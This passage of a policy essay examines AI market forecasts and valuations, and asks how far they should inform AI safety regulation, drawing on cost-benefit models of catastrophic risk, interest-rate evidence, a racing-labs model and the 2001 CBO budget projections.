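| UK government | Up to £47 billion a year over a decade | Gain in national output | The International Monetary Fund's productivity estimate | About 2035 |

The two Chinese forecasts contradict each other. In March 2026 Zheng Shanjie, who heads the planning commission, said that AI-related industries would be worth more than 10 trillion yuan by 2030 (Xinhua, *China's AI-related industries to top 10t yuan by 2030*, 2026). Four weeks later CCID, a research institute affiliated with the industry ministry, forecast 12.6 trillion yuan for the core AI industry alone (Ma, *China's AI core industry to hit 12.6t yuan by 2030*, 2026). The core industry can't be larger than the wider group that includes it, so the two bodies must be counting different things.

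CCID's forecast starts from a core sector worth 4.77 trillion yuan in 2025, four times the minister's figure of 1.2 trillion for the same year, although CCID is affiliated with his ministry. China has already passed its 2030 target for the core sector by the minister's count, and by CCID's count it had done so by 2023, when the sector was worth 2.0 trillion yuan.

Ma also puts the AI sector's share of all digital revenue at 13.7% in 2025, 25.1% in 2030 and 47.7% in 2035. Total digital revenue would then be about 35 trillion, 50 trillion and 62 trillion yuan, or about 30 trillion, 38 trillion and 32 trillion without AI. CCID therefore expects AI to grow by 17 trillion yuan in the five years after 2030 while the rest of the digital economy shrinks by about 5 trillion. Some customers will switch from ordinary software to AI, but much of the shift could come from relabelling existing products,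 as happened with nanotechnology. The forecast could then come true without anyone spending more.

UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* gives a forecast that implies the AI market will grow about 38% a year for ten years, from $189 billion in 2023. UNCTAD compiles such market sizes from the reports of market research companies, so the figure is not its own estimate. At that growth rate, the market would reach about $500 billion in 2026. Nvidia's data centre sales alone were running at about $300 billion a year by spring 2026. The forecast is probably already too low if UNCTAD's market includes chips, but it may be too high if the market covers only software and services.

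The UK government published its figure in January 2025, when it launched its *AI Opportunities Action Plan*. The International Monetary Fund had estimated that AI could raise productivity growth by as much as 1.5 percentage points a year if the country fully embraced it, and the government wrote that this could be worth up to an average of £47 billion a year over a decade. Unlike in some earlier announcements, the government kept both the "up to" and the condition. Readers could still easily think that output would be £47 billion higher in each year of the decade. The UK economy produces roughly £3 trillion a year, and 1.5% of that is about £45 billion, so the £47 billion is almost certainly the amount that each year adds on top of the last. By the tenth year, output would be about £470 billion higher.

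British productivity has grown by roughly 0.5% a year since the 2008 financial crisis. An extra 1.5 percentage points from AI would quadruple that rate, which makes the forecast bolder than it looks and also easier to test. An increase that large would show up in official statistics within a few years, well before 2035, and testing it would not require a model of what productivity would have been without AI.

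## How far should AI valuations shape safety policy?

Governments also cite AI's economic value when they argue about safety rules. In December 2025 US President Donald Trump signed an executive order against state laws on AI. He wrote in the order (Federal Register, 2025) that his administration's policies had "led to trillions of dollars of investments across the country". He concluded that American AI companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" to win a race with foreign adversaries. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the most onerous ones. States on that list would lose access to some federal broadband money.

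The order gives no date, source or definition for the "trillions". The figure reflects what companies expect AI to earn, and it probably includes promises as well as spending. It is also weak evidence that state laws drive investors away, since states were already passing such laws when the money arrived. Supporters of the order can reply that the law it criticises by name, Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, had not yet taken effect, and that fifty sets of rules are hardest on start-ups, which account for little of the investment.

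Congress had already rejected an override of state laws, which Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025) called a significant defeat for the White House. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a later House proposal to suspend state laws for three years, which a safety group said did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Three months later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted to combine an override with a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. A single national standard can therefore be stricter than the state laws it replaces. The cost of complying with fifty sets of rules is a reason to have one set, but it doesn't determine how strict that set should be.

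When the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems by up to 16 months, it estimated that its whole package of digital reforms would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The UK government published its figure of £47 billion a year alongside a plan that asked regulators to report on how they had helped AI-driven growth. The Commission's figure is more useful for judging a safety rule because it estimates what rules cost, though it leaves out the harm those rules might prevent.

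### What a valuation measures

In theory, a company's valuation equals all the profit that investors expect it to earn for its owners, with later profits counted for less:

valuation = sum over future years of (expected profit ÷ (1 + discount rate)^years from now)

A company that investors expect to earn $100 billion a year forever is worth $1 trillion at a discount rate of 10%. If the rate falls to 5%, the company is worth $2 trillion, even though its products and profits have not changed.

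A company's expected profits don't show how uncertain those profits are. Suppose investors are certain that one company's future profits are worth $1 trillion today. A second company has a 10% chance of profits worth $10 trillion and a 90% chance of earning nothing. Its expected profits are also worth $1 trillion, so both companies have the same valuation, apart from a discount for the second one's risk.

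The first company might sell dependable office software, while the second might be trying, probably without success, to build a system that does most of the world's paid work. A safety regulator should worry much more about the second. Prices of options, which are contracts to buy or sell shares later at a fixed price, give some indication of how wide the range of outcomes is, but only for listed companies and mostly for the next few years.

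A valuation also leaves out benefits to users. Someone who would pay $100 a month for an AI assistant and gets it for $20 gains $80 a month that investors don't receive. A valuation can overstate benefits too, because some of an AI company's profits may come from its competitors, whose valuations fall as its own rises. Officials who treat the valuation of AI companies as AI's value to society make both errors, which may not cancel out.

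### Why the price leaves out harm to outsiders

Suppose an AI company is worth $200 billion, makes $10 billion a year in profit, and has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that would cost other people $2 trillion. The expected harm is $20 billion a year, twice the company's profit. But its shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so their expected loss is 1% of $200 billion, or $2 billion a year. They still expect to gain $8 billion a year from a company that may do more harm than good. In practice they would expect to lose even less, because victims would have to prove in court that the company's system caused the damage.

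Prices are even less informative about human extinction. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) uses the standard theory that an asset's price depends on how much investors would value its payment in each possible future. No payment has any value in a future without people, so the ratio between the prices of two assets that pay out in the same year depends only on futures in which people survive.

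High share prices relative to bonds don't show that investors think AI is safe, because extinction risk lowers both prices by the same proportion. For example, a bond that pays $100 in 2040 and a share that pays $200 would cost $100 and $200 today if survival were certain, ignoring interest and ordinary risk. If investors see a 10% chance of extinction before 2040, the prices are $90 and $180, so the share still costs twice as much as the bond.

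### Does a high value call for weaker rules or stronger ones?

Trump's order represents the view that restraint is expensive when an industry is valuable, and delay is the best example. If AI's future benefits are worth $10 trillion today, postponing all of them by a year costs about $500 billion at a discount rate of 5%. Some economists add that speed can be safer. Stanford economist Charles Jones summarises work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggesting that humanity may be advanced enough to face great dangers but not yet rich enough to spend enough on protection. Faster growth would then shorten the dangerous period.

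*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) summarises a 2024 model by Jones in which explosive growth outweighs the risk of extinction in only two cases. One is that people's well-being keeps rising by about the same amount each time their income doubles, however rich they already are. The other is that AI greatly lengthens their lives. Otherwise, people who are already comfortable gain too little from extra money to justify risking their lives. High AI valuations are evidence about financial gains, but they provide very little evidence about whether AI will lengthen lives.

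The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, draws the opposite lesson from AI's commercial success. Its *Beyond the AI hype*, written in early 2025, cites billions of dollars of actual sales as evidence that AI might transform society within years, and calls for "responsible action, not reckless acceleration" in response. The analysts were right that demand was real. OpenAI, which then expected $3.7 billion of revenue for 2024, had annualized revenue more than ten times as high by September 2026.

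Sales are a poor guide to how dangerous an AI system is. A system that places advertisements can earn billions without putting lives at risk, and a model that anyone can download for free could help someone make a weapon. Valuations may also rise because interest rates fall, which doesn't make any system more powerful.

A third group would judge hazards by tests of what a system can do and records of what has gone wrong. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes one such proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, in which independent assessors would estimate the risk each company creates and the government would cap it. The Senate negotiators' power to block unsafe models also seems to depend on the model rather than its developer's valuation.

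Testing AI systems and tracking incidents is the best way to judge how dangerous a system is, but tests can miss a dangerous ability, and incidents come too late to protect the first victims. To decide how much a safeguard should be allowed to cost, officials also need some estimate of the benefits they would be giving up.

### How much is it worth paying to reduce the risk?

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates the value of reducing AI risk without using AI valuations. He assumes that companies will develop AI in any case, and he counts only people who are alive today. US agencies spend up to about $10 million to prevent one death, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). He also notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which carried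 a mortality risk of around 0.3%, though he concedes that this may not have been the best response.

Jones assumes in his central case that AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a sum equal to one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Because the inputs are uncertain, he ran 10 million simulations with other values, including risks from 0% to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. Spending at least 1% was justified in 65% of the simulations, and spending nothing was best in 33%, mainly those with a low risk and ineffective spending.

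These results look too high on Jones's own assumptions. Spending one year's GDP would cost $85,000 per person and cut the risk by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth $25,000 if a life is valued at $10 million. The full programme would cost about $134,000 per person and lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000. The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the paper. The model measures income over ten-year periods but values life using a single year's consumption, which overstates the value of life relative to income by a factor of ten.

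If so, Jones's recommendation of 15.8% of GDP is correct for a 10% risk of extinction, and the 8.3% he gives for half his central risk is correct for a 5% risk. In a survey he cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. His conclusion therefore holds for anyone who accepts those estimates. For the 1% risk he chose as a cautious estimate, his central case would justify no spending.

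This calculation does not include the valuation of AI companies. It does include AI's economic promise, but with the opposite effect from the one it has in Trump's order. If AI makes the survivors richer and longer-lived, they have more to lose, so it is worth spending more to protect them.

One percent of US GDP is about $340 billion a year, or 40% of what companies now invest in American data centres. Actual spending on safety has been tiny by comparison. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites an estimate that the world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020, and concludes that underinvestment in safety is "colossal". That estimate is old, and nobody has measured how much risk each extra billion would remove if spending rose to hundreds of billions.

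### What do interest rates say about AI?

Interest rates might show what investors expect from AI more clearly than share prices do. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation) would rise sharply if investors expected either enormous growth or extinction. People who expect to be either much richer or dead in twenty years have little reason to save today, and when people save less, borrowers have to pay higher interest.

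A textbook formula gives the size of the effect. The real interest rate is roughly people's impatience, plus expected growth multiplied by their dislike of uneven consumption, plus the yearly risk of death. Suppose impatience is 1%, dislike of uneven consumption is 1, growth is 2%, and the risk of death is negligible. The rate is then 3%. If investors expected growth of 30% a year, the threshold that Chow and colleagues use for transformative AI, the rate would be 31%. If they expected normal growth and a 5% yearly chance of extinction, it would be 8%.

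Chow and colleagues found that high real interest rates have tended to come before high growth in the US, the UK, Australia and Canada. They concede that this evidence is only correlational and that the observations are not independent, but survey data from 89 countries gave similar results. They think share prices are a worse signal because faster growth raises both future profits and the interest rate used to discount them, and a risk of extinction pushes prices down.

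Real interest rates have stayed far below 31%. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, explains that if the markets are right, the theory implies transformative AI "is not coming for some time". It then objects that economic growth "is not really one thing", so growth need not affect saving in one way.

Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, objects to the theory itself. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes his summary of a model in which growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain how this can happen. If the gains from AI go mostly to shareholders, the households whose savings set the price of safe bonds may expect to become poorer and so save more, which lowers rates.

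Andrews and Farboodi also tested how investors react to news. They examined US government bond yields before and after major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which fell on 30 days from November 2022 to December 2025. Yields at some maturities fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus brought forward their predicted date for general AI. Yields did not rise around the disappointing releases.

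In a simple model, the fall in yields after each release would mean either that investors lowered their forecast of annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points, or that they lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points. Extreme outcomes in the model include both extinction and abundance so great that money stops mattering, so a regulator can't tell from the fall in yields which of them investors had in mind.

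Howard Kung, James Paron and a co-author offer a more optimistic explanation in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. Faster growth raises tax revenue much more than public spending, which makes government debt safer and lowers its yield. By their estimate, an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US debt. The same fall in yields could therefore reflect slower growth, faster growth or a change in the risk of disaster. Andrews and Farboodi's conclusion that investors take transformative AI seriously seems fair, but a fall in yields with three possible explanations can't justify tightening or loosening a safety rule.

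### A break-even case

Officials can still reason about a safety rule without knowing AI's true value. Suppose AI will bring $10 trillion in benefits, and a rule to guard against a $100 trillion catastrophe would cost 1% of those benefits, or $100 billion. The rule breaks even if it lowers the probability of the catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, because 0.1% of $100 trillion is $100 billion.

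If the forecast was five times too high, about as wrong as the European Commission's biotechnology forecast, the benefits are worth only $2 trillion. The rule then costs $20 billion and pays for itself if it lowers the probability by 0.02 points. Overstating the benefits therefore makes the rule look more expensive than it is.

This assumes that the danger stays the same however large the market becomes. A bigger market could be more dangerous, since more people would use the systems and companies would have more reason to hurry. The table shows what share of the risk the rule would have to remove to break even.

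| | Benefits of $10 trillion | Benefits of $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the rule, at 1% of benefits | $100 billion | $20 billion |
| Break-even cut in the risk | 0.1 points | 0.02 points |
| Share of the risk to remove, if the risk is 1% in both cases | 10% | 2% |
| Share to remove, if the risk is proportional to the benefits (1% and 0.2%) | 10% | 10% |
| Share to remove, if the risk grows with the square of the benefits (1% and 0.04%) | 10% | 50% |

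If the risk grows in proportion to the market, the rule is worth having if it removes a tenth of the risk, regardless of AI's value. If the risk grows faster than the market, a higher value strengthens the case for the rule.

The cost of the rule matters just as much. A rule that delayed all of AI's benefits by a year would cost about 5% of them, so it would need to lower the risk by 0.5 percentage points. A rule with a fixed compliance cost of $100 billion would need to lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, even if the benefits were only $2 trillion. Overstating the benefits would therefore not bias the result against that rule.

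The probability of a catastrophe is much more uncertain than any of the other numbers. Jones uses values from 0% to 2%, the surveyed researchers gave medians of 5% or 10%, and the AI Futures Project uses 75% in a worked example. Official market forecasts have missed by factors of five or ten, a small range by comparison. Better evidence on how much a particular safeguard lowers the risk would improve the decision more than a better valuation.

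### Why a bigger prize can mean more danger

Gan gives a reason to expect the risk of an AI catastrophe to grow with the size of the commercial prize. He models three AI labs that each choose how much of their computing power to devote to improving their systems. The lab that finishes first is the most likely to win the prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. Each lab gains from moving faster but bears only part of the added risk.

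In Gan's central scenario, racing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A shared limit on research, set to serve the labs' joint interests, would extend this to 69 months and lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 4.1%. Competition for the prize accounts for about 65% of that difference, or 44% if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is assumed to be 25%. The rest comes from each lab ignoring the danger to the others.

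Gan says these numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. He took the 75% from the AI Futures Project's example and set the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at the speed he had assumed. In his model, no strength of contest produces that speed if the full-speed probability is below about 12%. Slowing down also lowers the risk only if researchers use the extra time well to improve safety, because people are exposed to dangerous models for more months.

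In the model, these labs race harder when more of the value goes to whoever finishes first, not simply when their valuations are high. If every payoff doubled, each lab would gain twice as much from speed and lose twice as much in a catastrophe, so its choice would be the same. Regulators should therefore look at why investors value a lab so highly. A lab that investors expect to dominate its market probably has a stronger incentive to hurry than an equally valued lab that they expect to be one of several profitable competitors.

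As the market grows, labs can also afford more safety work. In Gan's model this reduces the danger, but not enough. Requiring every lab to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 75% to 53.6%. Gan also argues that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, won't slow the race. It provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit speed.

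The model leaves out what customers gain from better AI, so it can explain why labs hurry but can't show whether the world would be better off waiting 69 months. People who share Trump's view care most about what would be lost by waiting.

### The surplus that never came

The United States has built a national plan on a technology boom once before. In January 2001, ten months after share prices began to fall, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), Congress's non-partisan budget analyst, still expected steady growth. The Center for Economic and Policy Research (CEPR) in Washington compares the CBO's projections with what happened.

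| Year | Projected GDP growth | Actual growth | Projected change in jobs | Actual change in jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 2.4% | 1.0% | +1.0 million | −1.7 million |
| 2002 | 3.4% | 1.7% | +1.7 million | −0.5 million |
| 2003 | 3.3% | 2.8% | +1.8 million | +0.1 million |

By 2003 the economy was only about 3.5% smaller than CBO had projected, but it had 6.6 million fewer jobs. The effect on the budget was larger. In January 2001 CBO projected surpluses totalling $5.6 trillion for 2002 to 2011, but a year later it projected $1.6 trillion (CBO 2002).

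New laws, chiefly the tax cuts of June 2001 and extra spending, caused about 60% of that first drop. The end of the boom accounted for more of the shortfall at first. CBO had projected a surplus of $313 billion for 2002, but the government ran a deficit of $158 billion. New laws explain about a third of that gap, and the weaker economy explains a quarter. Budget analysts call the rest technical, meaning that neither new laws nor the economic forecast accounts for it. Over the full ten years, the budget fell short of the projection by $11.8 trillion, according to TaxProf Blog.

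CBO had not promised the money. CBO (2012) says its baseline projections are "not intended as a forecast of future outcomes" because, like the US energy agency's projections, they assume that current laws stay in force. *Uncertainty in Budget Projections*, a paper by Congress's research service, quotes CBO's 2001 warning that the outlook was "a fan of probabilities" that widened over time. Politicians nevertheless based their commitments on the middle of that range.

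The Two Cents article notes that voters want tax cuts when growth brings a windfall, but almost nobody asks for tax rises when growth disappoints. Safety rules could easily follow the same pattern. A government might drop a safeguard to protect an industry that it expects to be worth $10 trillion. If valuations then collapsed, the AI systems would still be just as capable, and the government would have to restore the safeguard with less money and less public interest.

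CEPR's warning discusses only the crashes of 2001 and 2008, when CBO's forecasts were bound to look worst, and neither crash justifies its confidence that AI is a bubble. Investors overpaid for internet companies before the 2001 crash, but they were right that the technology would transform the economy. A fall in AI valuations would therefore not show that AI systems are weak or safe.

### Where valuations are useful

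The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide annual revenue for the most serious violations. For OpenAI in spring 2026, 7% of annualized revenue was about $1.75 billion, or 0.2% of its $852 billion valuation. If breaking a rule helped a company like this launch a product early and raised its valuation by 1%, its shareholders would gain $8.5 billion, almost five times the largest possible fine. Comparing fines with valuations shows whether the fines can deter companies. But a valuation would be an awkward basis for setting fines, because it changes constantly and a company can have a high valuation but little cash.

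A government that makes AI companies liable for accidents needs to know whether they could pay. A valuation gives a rough idea, but a company worth $200 billion might be worth $20 billion the day after its system caused a disaster, and it could then raise very little by selling shares. Required insurance, or a fund that all developers pay into, would still be available. Insurers would also have to estimate how much damage a company might do to others, so their prices would give regulators information that a valuation leaves out.

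**Regulators' budgets.** AI companies pay many of their researchers partly in shares. If a researcher earns $300,000 in salary and $700,000 in shares, and the company's valuation doubles, a regulator who wants to hire that person has to compete with $1.7 million instead of $1 million. Valuations therefore help a finance ministry judge what a competent regulator will cost. A levy on valuations would be a bad way to raise the money, though, because it would bring in the least after a crash, when there would be as many systems to inspect as before. A levy on spending on computing power would probably be steadier. A rate of 0.1% on today's $840 billion of American data centre investment would raise $840 million a year.

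**Financial stability.** Central banks and financial supervisors need valuations most, because a fall in prices is itself the danger they face. If households own $1 trillion of AI shares, the price halves, and they spend 3 cents less a year for each dollar they lose, annual spending falls by $15 billion. If investment in data centres collapsed too, the loss would be closer to Furman's half a percentage point of growth. The larger danger may be in exposures that nobody is monitoring. CEPR notes that few people knew before 2008 that the insurer AIG had guaranteed hundreds of billions of dollars of mortgage-backed securities. Supervisors could ask banks, insurers and pension funds now what they would lose if AI shares halved and the companies that borrowed to build data centres stopped repaying their loans.
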